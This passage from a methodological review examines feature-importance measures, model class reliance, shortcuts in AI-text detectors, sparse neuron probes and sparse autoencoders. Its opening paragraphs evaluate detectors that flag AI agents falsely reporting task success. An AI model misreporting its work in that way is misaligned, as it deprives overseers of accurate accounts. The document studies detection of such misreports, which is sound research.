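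On the random split, a detector could also make up for the 30 removed phrases by learning which tasks usually fail and recognizing them by their details, because many agents attempted the same tasks. When Advani kept all attempts at a task in the same part of the data, XGBoost's AUROC fell to 0.825, with a standard deviation of 0.025 over five splits. Advani reports results without the 30 phrases only for the random split. The unchanged AUROC shows that a detector can do as well on that split without them, but not which phrases the original detector relied on.

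Two of Advani's other tests better address the worry about labels. In the first, a detector trained on the whole conversation except the closing message, where the labeling phrases were found, still reached 0.924, although recognizing tasks may have helped there too. The second used a different set of tasks, in which agents recorded success or failure in a database and the features were the sequence of commands they issued. Labels and features shared no text, and AUROC was 0.953 with tasks kept apart. This is good evidence that a detector can identify false success without relearning a labeling rule, but it comes from a different detector on different data.

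### Model class reliance

Shuffling a feature, as Sadeghi and Karami did with redshift, measures how much a single model relies on it. Another equally accurate model might rely on different features, so Fisher, Rudin and Dominici recommend measuring the range of reliance across all models of nearly equal accuracy, which they call model class reliance.

A model's reliance on a feature is again its loss with the feature scrambled, divided by its ordinary loss. The analyst chooses a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth, and a tolerance ε. The good models are those in the class whose loss is within ε of the best model's. Model class reliance is the interval from the smallest to the largest reliance on the feature among the good models.

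If the upper end of the interval is close to 1, no good model relies much on the feature. If the lower end is well above 1, every good model relies on it. A wide interval starting at 1 means that good models differ in how much they rely on the feature, so an analyst has to examine the particular model in use.

In the five-feature example, the best possible error rate is 0.098. Suppose the class contains every possible classifier, and a good model is one with an error rate of at most 0.100. The intervals are:

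| Scrambled feature | Lowest reliance | Highest reliance |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| A2 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| B | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| N | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A1 and A2 together | 2.6 | 5.0 |

The interval for B, for example, runs from 1, the reliance of a model that uses only A1, to 2.0, the reliance of the best classifier. The best classifier predicts from A1 unless B and C both disagree with it, and scrambling B roughly doubles its error rate, from 0.098 to 0.200.

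These intervals distinguish cases that look the same on the feature-addition curve, which was flat at 0.900 whether the second feature was A2, B or N. N has an interval of exactly 1, so no good model gains anything from it. A2 can be anything from unused to dominant. The last row shows that every good model needs at least one of A1 and A2, although each has a lower end of 1 by itself. It is therefore important to scramble overlapping features as a group too. In the multi-agent study, the four features about the model working alone would be obvious candidates.

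Retraining without a feature provides part of the interval. If the loss rises by no more than ε, a model that ignores the feature is among the good ones, and the interval reaches down to 1. Tolay's retrained detector puts the lower end for Number at 1 or below for almost any reasonable tolerance. It doesn't determine the upper end, which may be high given how strongly the original model relied on Number.

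For redshift, the answer depends on the tolerance. With 1 minus macro F1 as the loss, Sadeghi and Karami's model has a reliance on redshift of about 32, because shuffling redshift raises the loss from 0.017 to 0.548. If the tolerance is 0.03, their model without redshift counts as good, so the interval includes 1. None of the models they trained without redshift would qualify at a tolerance of 0.01.

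Model class reliance measures how much a model relies on a feature better than a retrained curve does, because it keeps each model fixed while changing its inputs. Its interval also covers all the good models, so it doesn't depend on which of two duplicate features one training run happened to use. This is useful when a company keeps its model secret, because a narrow interval limits how much the reliance on a feature can vary among equally accurate models of that class.

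The main difficulty is finding the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among all good models. For a flexible class such as large neural networks, nobody can check every good model. A practical substitute is to train many models and record how much each relies on the feature, but the resulting range is usually too narrow because the most extreme models may be missing. The 10,000 logistic regressions that Bensmail fitted to tumor data are one such sample.

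Scrambling also creates inputs unlike the real data, as it did with pixels. A1 and A2 always match in the real data, so a model can be accurate on that data however it behaves when they differ. The upper end of 5.1 for A1 comes from a model that makes the worst possible predictions when they differ. Scrambling A1 and A2 together avoids this problem because the two copies still match.

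## Detectors of AI-written text

Redshift helped the galaxy classifier partly through a shortcut, which failed on data from another survey. Shortcuts are a particular concern for detectors of AI-written text, because the human and AI texts in a dataset usually come from different sources. Researchers may extract the human texts from web pages or PDF files and get the AI texts directly from a language model. A classifier can then learn to recognize the source instead of the author. This matters for the common claim that a few features of style, such as how often a text repeats words, identify AI writing.

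### Fourteen features and a "footprint"

In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) compared 4,998 human texts with 39,916 texts from eight language models. The texts cover five domains: Wikipedia, WikiHow, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories. The researchers computed 14 style features for each text and trained a logistic regression on equal numbers of human and AI texts. Its accuracy on held-out texts averaged 91.74 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

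They then scored each feature by how much accuracy fell after they shuffled its values. Three features came out on top:

- Lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, V/N.
- Entropy is −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w), where p(w) is the share of the text made up of the word w. It is high when a text spreads its words evenly over a large vocabulary.
- Burstiness is the standard deviation of the word counts divided by their mean.

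AI texts were about two standard deviations higher than human texts in lexical diversity and one standard deviation higher in entropy. Shan and colleagues conclude that AI generation leaves a small, consistent "footprint" made up mainly of these two features.

The closest they came to a feature-addition curve was retraining without the word count and the sentence count, which lowered accuracy from 91.74 to 90.98 percent. So 12 features are nearly as good as 14, but this doesn't show how well two or three would do, as a curve would have. A curve would also have taken little compute, because 14 features form only 91 pairs and 364 triples. The researchers could have trained a classifier on every one of them and seen exactly where the footprint ranked, without sampling random sets.

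The importance scores can't replace the curve, and they may not measure what the paper describes. Shan and colleagues write that they shuffled a feature in the training data and then retrained the classifier. But among the shortest quarter of the texts, shuffling lexical diversity reportedly lowered accuracy by 44.9 points, from 92.96 percent to 48 percent. A retrained classifier would still have 13 intact features and should not do worse than guessing. The scores look more like the result of shuffling without retraining, which measures how much the existing classifier relies on a feature. As with redshift, shuffling a feature can cause a large drop even though a retrained classifier would do nearly as well without it.

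### Pruning before ranking

Shan and colleagues started with 26 features and removed 12 before ranking the rest. They dropped a feature if it met any of four conditions:

1. It could be calculated from the same basic quantities as other features.
2. Its correlation with another feature was above 0.9 in either direction.
3. Its variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), was above 10. R² is the share of the feature's variance that the other features explain, so this means more than 90 percent.
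4. It added almost nothing to the predictions in any of the five domains.

Pruning the features first shortens any plateau in the ablation curve. The first three conditions remove near-duplicates, which would have produced flat steps, and the fourth removes weak features, which would have made up much of the tail. A curve over the remaining 14 features could not show how many of the original 26 were redundant, and the length of its plateau would depend partly on the cutoffs of 0.9 and 10.

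Pruning also makes the surviving features look more important, as the five-feature example shows. A logistic regression with the penalty that Shan and colleagues used divides the weight equally between A1 and its exact copy, A2. Shuffling A1 alone then lowers F1 by 0.051, because A2 still has half of the weight. If A2 is dropped before training, A1 gets the full weight, and shuffling it lowers F1 by 0.152. Retraining without A1 does not lower F1 while A2 is available, but lowers it by 0.102 after pruning. A1 now looks three times as important, and necessary, although its relationship to the label has not changed. Dropping A1 instead would give the same numbers for A2.

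Lexical diversity may also have gained importance from the removal of other features. The original 26 features included measures of repetition, which are absent from the final 14.

Some features still overlap after pruning. The 14 features include the number of words, the number of sentences, and the ratio of the two. The top three features are all calculated from the same list of word counts. The mean word count in the formula for burstiness is N/V, which is 1 divided by lexical diversity, and entropy cannot exceed log₂ V. If a curve leveled off after lexical diversity was added, redundancy would still be a likely reason.

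### How the ranking changes between conditions

Resampling one dataset shows whether a ranking is stable for that kind of data, but a detector also has to work on new kinds of text and new language models. Shan and colleagues ranked the features separately in 14 conditions: all texts together, each of the five domains, and each of the eight models. Across pairs of conditions, the rank correlation had a median of 0.43 and ranged from −0.55 to 0.86. Some of this disagreement is harmless because many features had an importance close to zero, so their order is mostly noise.

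The top of the ranking was more stable. Lexical diversity was among the top five features in 13 of the 14 conditions, and entropy in 12. The exception for lexical diversity was GPT-OSS 120B, the largest of the eight models and the hardest to detect, with a detection accuracy of 79.45 percent. For its texts, lexical diversity had an importance of 0.00 and burstiness ranked first.

The researchers also tested two proprietary models, and accuracy was 82.1 percent for Gemini-3-Flash and 78.6 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. Lexical diversity ranked first for one and fourth for the other, but entropy was not in the top five for either. The footprint also did not appear in human texts that a model had edited, where lexical diversity rose only slightly and entropy fell. The evidence that entropy is a general sign of AI writing is therefore weak.

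Shan and colleagues also left out one language model at a time and ranked the features on the rest. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.92, or 0.83 when they left out one domain at a time instead. These figures are much higher than 0.43 mainly because the rankings come from overlapping data. Any two share six of their seven models, or three of their four domains. The researchers also tested each classifier on the seven models it was trained on, not on the one left out. The result shows that no single model determines the pooled ranking, but it doesn't show that the ranking would suit a ninth model.

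A feature can also stay near the top of the ranking while its direction changes. Shan and colleagues found higher lexical diversity in AI texts, whereas *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) lists lower diversity as the expected sign of AI text. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026), Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues report average diversity for three datasets. It was higher in the AI texts of one (0.590 against 0.555), lower in those of another (0.608 against 0.626), and the same in the third. If the classifier is retrained for each point on the curve, the curve cannot reveal such a reversal, because each new classifier learns the direction again.

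### Three features against 284

El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, did draw a kind of curve. They used 284 features in 11 groups, with texts from 30 language models in ten domains. Each model had received the first 30 words of a human text and continued it. The researchers trained a linear support vector machine and tested it on two sets of texts. One had the same domains and models as the training data. The other had four new domains and two new models, GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol. They then removed one group at a time and retrained:

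| Group removed | Number of features | Macro F1, familiar domains and models | Macro F1, new domains and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.832 | 0.811 |
| Lexical richness | 3 | 0.689 | 0.575 |
| Information | 2 | 0.817 | 0.828 |
| Parts of speech | 18 | 0.821 | 0.799 |
| Surface (such as length) | 6 | 0.829 | 0.820 |
| Psycholinguistic | 77 | 0.829 | 0.834 |
| Sentence structure | 47 | 0.830 | 0.824 |
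| Emotion | 36 | 0.831 | 0.816 |
| Word forms | 58 | 0.831 | 0.840 |
| Semantic | 16 | 0.831 | 0.811 |
| Readability | 2 | 0.833 | 0.810 |
| Named entities | 19 | 0.833 | 0.812 |

The lexical richness group has only three features: lexical diversity, the share of content words, and the number of words that occur nowhere else in the dataset. Removing them lowered the score by 14.3 points on familiar data and 23.6 points on new data, where the remaining 281 features did little better than random guessing. Removing any other group lowered the score by at most 1.5 points, and often raised it on new data.

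El Attar and colleagues next removed the groups cumulatively, starting with the least important. In reverse order, the results form a feature-addition curve that starts with lexical richness and adds a whole group at each step. On familiar data, lexical richness alone scored 77.96 percent, while all 284 features scored 83.2 percent. On new data, lexical richness alone scored 89.36 percent, about 8 points more than the full set. Many of the other features had evidently led the classifier to learn patterns that did not hold in the new texts.

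The order of removal on the new data was apparently based on results from those same test texts, so the curve's highest point, 89.9 percent after four groups were removed, is somewhat optimistic. This does not affect the 89.36 percent, because lexical richness was also the most important group on familiar data, and an analyst could have chosen it without seeing the new texts.

Performance on new data varied a lot by domain. With all the features, macro F1 on news articles was 0.98 for GPT-4 and 0.99 for GPT-5.6-sol, but on conversational texts it was 0.49 and 0.44. Removing lexical richness lowered scores by 3 to 18 points when the researchers held out one family of models, and by 2 to 28 points when they held out one domain. But when they trained and tested on a single family, removing it slightly improved the results for OpenAI's models and for GLM, a Chinese family.

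Text length may explain part of the success of lexical richness. Longer texts repeat more words, so their lexical diversity is lower. In two of El Attar and colleagues' printed examples, the human texts have 978 and 1,191 tokens, while the AI versions have 160 and 190. Length is probably not the whole explanation, since the classifier without lexical richness still had the token count and did much worse. When Shan and colleagues split their texts into four groups by length, lexical diversity ranked first in each group.

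The third feature, the number of words found nowhere else in the dataset, can't be computed for a single new text because it depends on the other texts. It may also reflect how the researchers built the dataset. Several models continued the same openings, so a rare word that an opening suggests can appear in several AI texts and no longer count as unique, while each human text has only one version. The score of 89.36 percent is for all three features together, so it doesn't show how well lexical diversity would do alone.

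In *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) found that stylistic features worked much less well on new genres. They trained on legal texts, tweets and Wikipedia articles, and tested on news and reviews. A random forest that used only linguistic features had a macro F1 of 0.427 for English and 0.527 for Spanish, about the same as guessing. Adding features based on how predictable the text was to language models raised the scores to 0.889 and 0.867.

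Lexical diversity was the most useful of the added style groups. Removing it from the linguistic classifier lowered macro F1 by 0.038, averaged over both languages and two tasks. In the combined classifier, shuffling lexical diversity lowered macro F1 by 0.035, while shuffling the predictability scores lowered it by 0.299. A feature group can therefore rank first among style features and still contribute little to detection.

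### Paragraph counts and line breaks

Pudasaini and colleagues investigated whether detectors learn such dataset-specific patterns. They trained classifiers on two benchmark datasets, PAN and COLING, using recursive feature elimination to choose 30 of 38 features for each. By SHAP value, the most important feature on PAN was the variety of parts of speech. On COLING, it was the number of paragraphs, followed by how well a text compresses. The paragraph count is the number of non-empty stretches of text between line breaks, so it depends on formatting.

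The detector had learned to associate single-paragraph texts with AI. As evidence, Pudasaini and colleagues report a median of one paragraph for AI texts and 17 for human texts, but these medians cover only the texts that the detector classified correctly. It misclassified 2,753 of the 3,720 human texts in the test, and those also had a median of one paragraph. Leaving them out exaggerates the difference between AI and human texts, which average 3.8 and 7.1 paragraphs in the full dataset.

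The detector's F1 on this test is 0.81. Labeling every text as AI-written would give 0.77, because 63 percent of the texts were written by AI. The detector correctly identified only 26 percent of the human texts.

The classifiers also transferred poorly between datasets when compared with the same baseline, labeling everything as AI. Four classifiers trained on PAN had F1 scores of 95 to 97 percent there, but only 67 to 77 percent on COLING, no better than the baseline. When trained on COLING and tested on PAN, they scored 78 to 83 percent, but three of the four were within 2 points of the baseline's 78 percent. These scores are therefore weak support for Pudasaini and colleagues' suggestion that the more varied COLING data may produce more robust detectors.

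Some of what the classifiers learned transferred to a third dataset. The best single classifier trained on PAN had an average F1 of 64.0 percent there, while a combination of all four reached 94.6 percent. So one detector's failure doesn't prove that its features are useless elsewhere.

Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026), in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, provide more direct evidence of a shortcut. They examined ten collections of scientific texts from six sources. In several collections, the human texts kept the line breaks from their PDFs, while each AI text was a single block. Line breaks and three other formatting features separated human from AI texts with an AUROC of 0.996.

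In a test of a public detector, changing only the line breaks in AI-written abstracts reversed 20 to 27 percent of its correct decisions. Because the words stayed the same, those decisions must have depended on formatting.

For detectors trained on the affected collections, standardizing the formatting before training raised macro F1 on other, cleanly formatted collections from 0.33 to 0.65. A detector that gives every text the same label scores 0.33 when the classes are balanced.

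### Redrawing the curve with the ranking frozen

On a dataset with such a shortcut, a feature-addition curve would look excellent. With the four formatting features at the top of the ranking, performance would be nearly perfect by k = 4 and then level off. Neither held-out texts nor nested cross-validation would expose the problem, because the test texts come from the same sources and have the same formatting as the training texts. The ranking would also easily beat random feature sets, since the formatting features do predict the labels in that dataset.

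The analyst therefore needs to redraw the curve on texts from a new source, keeping the original ranking. A new ranking based on those texts could produce another steep curve, perhaps through a different shortcut, without showing whether the original top features still work.

With the ranking fixed, the analyst can either train new classifiers on the new texts or apply the original ones. The first option tests whether the features are still informative, and the second tests whether the learned rules still hold. The results can differ a lot, as an invented example with three features shows. The classes are balanced and the errors independent, so F1 equals accuracy:

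- The shortcut matches the label for 95 percent of the original texts and 50 percent of the new ones.
- The reversing feature matches it for 80 percent of the original texts and 20 percent of the new ones.
- The stable feature matches it for 75 percent of both.

| Features used | Original texts | New texts, new classifiers | New texts, original classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
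| Shortcut and reversing | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| All three | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The original classifiers always follow the shortcut, which is no better than chance on the new texts. New classifiers ignore it and learn to use the second feature in the opposite direction. The stable feature appears worthless in every column because it comes last and a stronger feature always outweighs it. Yet a classifier trained on that feature alone would score 0.75 on the new texts without retraining, which is higher than the original classifier scores with all three features. Similarly, lexical richness alone beat the full set of 284 features.

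Researchers must also produce the new texts differently from the old ones. El Attar and colleagues changed the domains and the language models, but GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol still continued the first 30 words of human texts. If that procedure makes AI texts shorter or causes them to share rare words, the new data would contain the same shortcut. A stricter test of lexical richness would use AI texts written from a short instruction and matched in length to the human ones.

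## Probing language models with a few internal features

Neural networks compute their own features of text, unlike the statistics that researchers design by hand. A language model splits text into tokens, and each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. The model uses these activations to predict the next token. A probe is a small classifier trained on the activations to predict a property of the text, such as whether it is in French. If a probe does well with only a few activations, researchers often conclude that the model represents the property in a few places.

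Papers in this field often call such a property a "feature", but "concept" is clearer when the probe's input features are units inside the model.

### Ranking neurons and keeping k

The most familiar units are neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function, which gives one number per token. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, proposed "sparse probing", in which a probe may use at most k neurons from one layer. Its simplest version works like this:

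1. Score each neuron by how much its average activation differs between examples with the concept and examples without it.
2. Keep the k neurons with the highest scores.
3. Fit a logistic regression on those k neurons.
4. Compute F1 on held-out examples, and repeat for other values of k.

The score of neuron j is

s_j = | (1/|P|) Σ_{i in P} x_ij − (1/|N|) Σ_{i in N} x_ij |

where x_ij is the neuron's activation on example i, and P and N are the sets of positive and negative examples. The logistic regression then estimates the probability of the concept as

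p = 1/(1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w_kx_k))

and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The result is a feature-addition curve with retraining.

The score takes a fraction of a second to compute, but it doesn't account for how much a neuron's activation varies within each class, so a neuron with large, noisy activations can outrank one with small, reliable activations. It also scores each neuron separately, so the top k can include near-duplicates.

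Gurnee and colleagues tested more than 100 concepts, from the grammatical role of a word to the occupation of a person named in the text. They used seven language models of the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each model and concept they took the layer with the best score, and then averaged F1 over all of them:

| Number of neurons | Ranked by mean difference | Ranked by L1-penalized probe | Random neurons |
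|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.832 | 0.818 | 0.573 |
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.853 | 0.629 |
| 4 | 0.874 | 0.882 | 0.690 |
| 8 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 0.755 |

The L1-penalized probe is a LASSO-style logistic regression on many neurons at once, and it ranks them by coefficient size. Of the five ranking methods, it had the lowest score with one neuron and the highest with eight, probably because a penalized model gives little weight to a neuron that duplicates another, which only matters when the probe uses several neurons.

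The neurons ranked highest by mean difference score 0.26 above random neurons at k = 1 and 0.14 above them at k = 8. Always answering "positive" would score about 0.33 on average, given the class proportions in these datasets, so the random neurons do surprisingly well. This is partly because the researchers drew them from the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean differences in each layer, which is half of a layer in the smallest model and a sixteenth in the largest. Reporting the best of 6 to 32 layers also raises the random scores. A neuron drawn at random from a whole layer would probably do worse, so the table probably understates how much the ranking helps.

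### What one neuron can miss

The phrase "social security" shows why a concept may need several neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer that all responded to it, but each also responded to many unrelated phrases. Because these unrelated phrases differed between neurons, the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. Researchers call this superposition, where the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of them.

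A curve that starts low and climbs can also occur without superposition. A probe for living female soccer players might need three neurons because the model has one for living people, one for women and one for soccer.

A high F1 at k = 1 can be misleading too. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for tokens in the titles of scientific papers, but more than half of its activations were on section titles. Section titles are rare among randomly chosen negative examples, so they barely lowered the neuron's precision in the test.

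### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition by rewriting a model's activations as a much larger set of units, few of which are active at once. With a as the list of activations and f as the list of new units, it computes

f = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which determines how active each unit is. The function σ sets negative or small values to zero. The second line is the decoder, which gives each unit a direction and adds up the directions of the active units to get â, an approximation of a. Training uses no labels. It makes â as close to a as possible while keeping few units active, either through a penalty or by allowing only a fixed number. If each unit ended up matching one concept, a probe for a concept would need only one unit.

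Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether probes trained on SAE units outperform ordinary probes. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a newspaper headline appeared on the front page, and recorded the language model Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they ranked the units by mean difference, kept the top 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic regression. For the ordinary probes, they fitted logistic regression and four other classifiers to the raw activations. They scored the probes by AUROC.

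Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a practitioner's choice by picking the method with the best validation score for each dataset, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Including them also didn't improve the average when there were few training examples, the classes were unequal or some labels were wrong. Overall, SAE probes beat the ordinary probes on 2.2 percent of the datasets. The researchers had used test scores to decide which SAEs to include, which could only have favored the SAE probes.

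This is good evidence that SAE units did not make better detectors. It is weaker evidence about concentration, because an ordinary probe could use every activation while an SAE probe could use at most 128 units.

The comparison also depended on how strong the ordinary probes were. When the SAE probes could use each unit's highest activation anywhere in the text, they outperformed the ordinary probes on 19.6 percent of 60 datasets. That share fell to 8.7 percent after the researchers gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine tokens too.

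Some single units did very well for reasons that would not hold on other data. One unit detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, which dropped to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. Another separated human-written from ChatGPT-written texts with an AUROC of 0.82, but it mostly responded to periods and other punctuation. In that dataset, AI texts more often ended in a period and human texts in a space. A sparse-probing curve for this label would start high because of this formatting difference. An ordinary logistic regression also responded most strongly to punctuation, so the SAE wasn't needed to find the problem, though its single units made it easy to notice.

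### A benchmark with known concepts

Nobody knows the full list of concepts that an SAE should find in a real language model, so *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 known concepts. Each concept is a direction in a 768-dimensional space, and each activation is a weighted sum of the roughly 34 concepts present. Some concepts tend to occur together, and many belong to a hierarchy, just as a golden retriever is a dog and a dog is an animal.

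The SAEs had 4,096 units, and each unit was matched to the concept with the closest direction. Any activation of a unit counted as a prediction that its concept was present. The best type of SAE reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression on the raw activations reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most frequent concepts, so the activations contained information about the concepts that the SAE units captured only partly. Every concept in the benchmark is a linear direction, so nonlinear concepts can't explain the gap.

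However, the two scores come from very different classifiers. The logistic regression used labels, 768 inputs and a fitted threshold, while the SAE classifier used one unit, no labels and a threshold of zero. If a unit is weakly active when its concept is absent, a higher threshold would raise its F1. SAEs that allowed more active units had higher recall but lower precision, so the choice of threshold probably matters. The 0.88 is also a single score rather than a curve, and a probe on several units per concept might do better.

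### How splitting and absorption bend the curve

The start of a concept's curve can change when an SAE splits the concept's feature, replacing one general unit with several narrow ones. Neurons can split too. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model may have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in computer code and shouting, where a small model has one neuron for words in capitals.

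In feature absorption, a unit for a general concept exists but stays inactive in certain special cases. This results from the pressure to keep few units active. Describing a golden retriever with one unit for "dog" and another for "golden retriever" takes two active units. If the direction of the "golden retriever" unit also includes "dog", one is enough. The "dog" unit then responds to other dogs but not to golden retrievers.

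An invented example shows the effect on F1. Suppose the units never respond when the concept is absent, so precision is always 1. In the split version, four units each cover a quarter of the positive examples. In the absorbed version, a general unit covers 80 percent, and two special-case units cover 10 percent each. If recall is r, F1 is 2r/(1 + r):

| Number of units | One unit for the concept | Absorbed | Split into four |
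|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three SAEs contain the same information about the concept, but a reader who looked only at k = 1 would conclude that the third barely represents it.

The table assumes that the ranking puts the right units first, but ranking by mean difference may not do this. Suppose every unit has an activation of 1 when active. The special-case units are each active on 10 percent of positive examples and no negative ones, so each scores 0.1. An unrelated unit that is active on 30 percent of positives and 10 percent of negatives scores 0.2 and ranks above them, although it is too unreliable to change any prediction. With 20 such unrelated units, the absorbed curve would stay at 0.89 from k = 1 to k = 21 and then rise to 1. A researcher who stopped at k = 16 would see a plateau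 and might assume that the remaining units would not raise F1.

### SAEs with random parts

The same-size random-set test checks a ranking by drawing other units from the same trained SAE, so it can't show whether training the SAE was necessary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* by fixing parts of an SAE at random values and training only the rest. They then ranked the units by mean difference as usual and fitted probes to the top one or five.

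They compared three such versions with a fully trained SAE. One had a random decoder, and another a decoder that had to stay close to its random starting point. The third had a random encoder, so that training could adjust only the decoder and the level at which each unit becomes active. These are the average probing accuracies for two layers of the language model Gemma-2-2B, where guessing gives 0.50:

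| SAE | Layer 12, one unit | Layer 12, five units | Layer 19, one unit | Layer 19, five units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.806 | 0.900 |
| Random decoder | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.730 | 0.818 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.758 | 0.823 |
| Random encoder | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.722 | 0.812 |

With a single unit, the trained SAE was significantly better than the partly random ones in 21 of 30 comparisons, even though each comparison had only three training runs per version. Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the partly random SAEs match the trained ones is therefore too strong. The results better support their more cautious conclusion that a good probing score is not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful concepts.

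The random encoder is the most relevant control for a probe, because a probe uses the units' activations and not the decoder. In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) found that freezing a random decoder in a video SAE made reconstruction much worse but barely changed probe accuracy, which was 19.6 percent, compared with 19.7 percent for a trained decoder. In the table, the random encoder kept between 62 and 78 percent of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing, so most of that advantage did not depend on training the encoder.

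Random units can do this well because there are so many to choose from. These SAEs had 73,728 units, each responding to one direction in a 2,304-dimensional space. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the direction that best separates two classes, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means a perfect match. The best of 73,728 random directions reaches about 0.09. This overlap is real and remains on held-out texts, whereas the good score from choosing the strongest of many noise genes disappeared on new patients.

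If random units produced an equally steep curve, the SAE's curve would still show that the concept is easy to read from the model's activations, and that a search through thousands of units can find a few that follow it. But it would not be evidence that the SAE had learned the concept, or that the chosen units have a special role in the language model.

### Decodable and used

Even a curve that random units cannot match is weak evidence of how the language model uses the information. It shows that the information is decodable, meaning that a classifier can recover it from the activations. The model uses the information if removing it changes the model's output. Units A1 and A2, for example, carry the same information. If the later layers use only A2, a probe on A1 would still work perfectly, but removing A1 would not change the model's output.

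Researchers have to change a model's activations while it runs to find out which features it uses. Gurnee and colleagues did this by setting a neuron that responds to French to zero at every token. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, this raised the prediction loss on French text by 8 percent. In the largest, which has about 524,000, removing one French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 percent. They also removed single neurons that predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive, and this hardly affected the model's answers to questions about those facts. They suggest that either earlier layers had already computed the fact or other neurons could replace the missing one.

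Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, found much larger effects when they removed several SAE units together from Gemma-2-2B. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to pairs of trigger words, and the model must find one of the pairs in a list of random words and answer with its label. The researchers looked for units that were active on at least 90 percent of the examples, and consistently so across different groups of prompts, and found nine for one type of SAE.

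They set these nine units to zero at the last token of the prompt and let the rest of the model run. To avoid other changes, they added back the part of the activations that the SAE cannot reconstruct. They kept only examples that the intact model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100 percent. It fell to 18.4 percent. They repeated this with 20 control sets of nine units that were active about as often and as strongly as the original nine, and accuracy averaged 93.6 percent, with a standard deviation of 4.0.

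This experiment tests the language model itself, because the model's own layers compute the answer from the altered activations. The matched controls also ease the usual worry that masking makes inputs unfamiliar, since removing other units of similar strength did little damage.

However, the experiment does not validate an importance ranking. Hoang and colleagues chose the nine units by how consistently they were active and removed them all at once, so the result doesn't show which units matter most or whether each is needed. The units may also not be specific to the task. In the same SAE, the researchers found five units for a task that involves copying words from earlier in the prompt, and four of these were among the nine.

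The size of the effect also varied between SAEs trained on the same layer. On the copying task, removing the selected units lowered accuracy to about 65 percent with two types of SAE. With a third type, accuracy fell only to 95.7 percent, compared with 98.3 percent for the controls.

Dokme and Vishwanath report a result that looks similar but concerns only a probe. They trained an SAE on the activations of DINOv2, an image model, for the frames of short videos, and encouraged the same units to stay active from one frame to the next. A linear probe on the SAE units then classified each video as one of 174 actions. When they set the ten units with the largest probe weights to zero, without retraining the probe, its accuracy fell from 20.2 to 10.9 percent. With ten random units set to zero instead, it was 20.4 percent.

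DINOv2 never processed the altered units, so the experiment cannot show that it uses them. It shows that this probe relied on them. Even that is less clear than the numbers suggest, because removing more units did less harm:

| Number of units removed | Accuracy without the top-ranked units | Accuracy without random units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 10.9% | 20.4% |
| 50 | 13.4% | 20.1% |
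| 100 | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| 500 | 14.1% | 17.4% |

Removing more information cannot make a task easier. Dokme and Vishwanath attribute such partial recoveries to units with positive and negative weights that balance each other. If so, removing ten of them upsets the balance, and removing their counterparts partly restores it. A new probe trained without the ten units could adjust its weights and might lose far less than 9 points.

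The random control is also weaker than the one for the language model. Only 64 of the 6,144 units are active at any one place in a frame, so a random set of ten has an average of 0.1 active units there. A fairer control would use units that are active as often and as strongly as the top ten. For each kind of SAE, the researchers also reported the trained version that was most sensitive to removal, which may make the drop look larger than usual.

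### Concentration depends on the representation

Dokme and Vishwanath also tested a standard SAE trained on the same activations without the extra temporal objective. Removing its top ten units lowered the probe's score by only 1 point, from 19.1 to 18.1 percent. The videos, actions and image model were the same for both SAEs, so the SAE's encoding of the activations determined how much the probe depended on a few units.

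Fiorentino and colleagues' protein curves are another example. Performance leveled off with physico-chemical features but kept rising with structural ones, although the proteins, labels and type of classifier were the same. The rankings used no labels and favored features that preserve the distances between proteins in the full feature set. For the physico-chemical features, those distances alone were enough to predict where performance would level off. That plateau therefore depended largely on how the features overlap, and it does not mean that the biological property has only a few causes.

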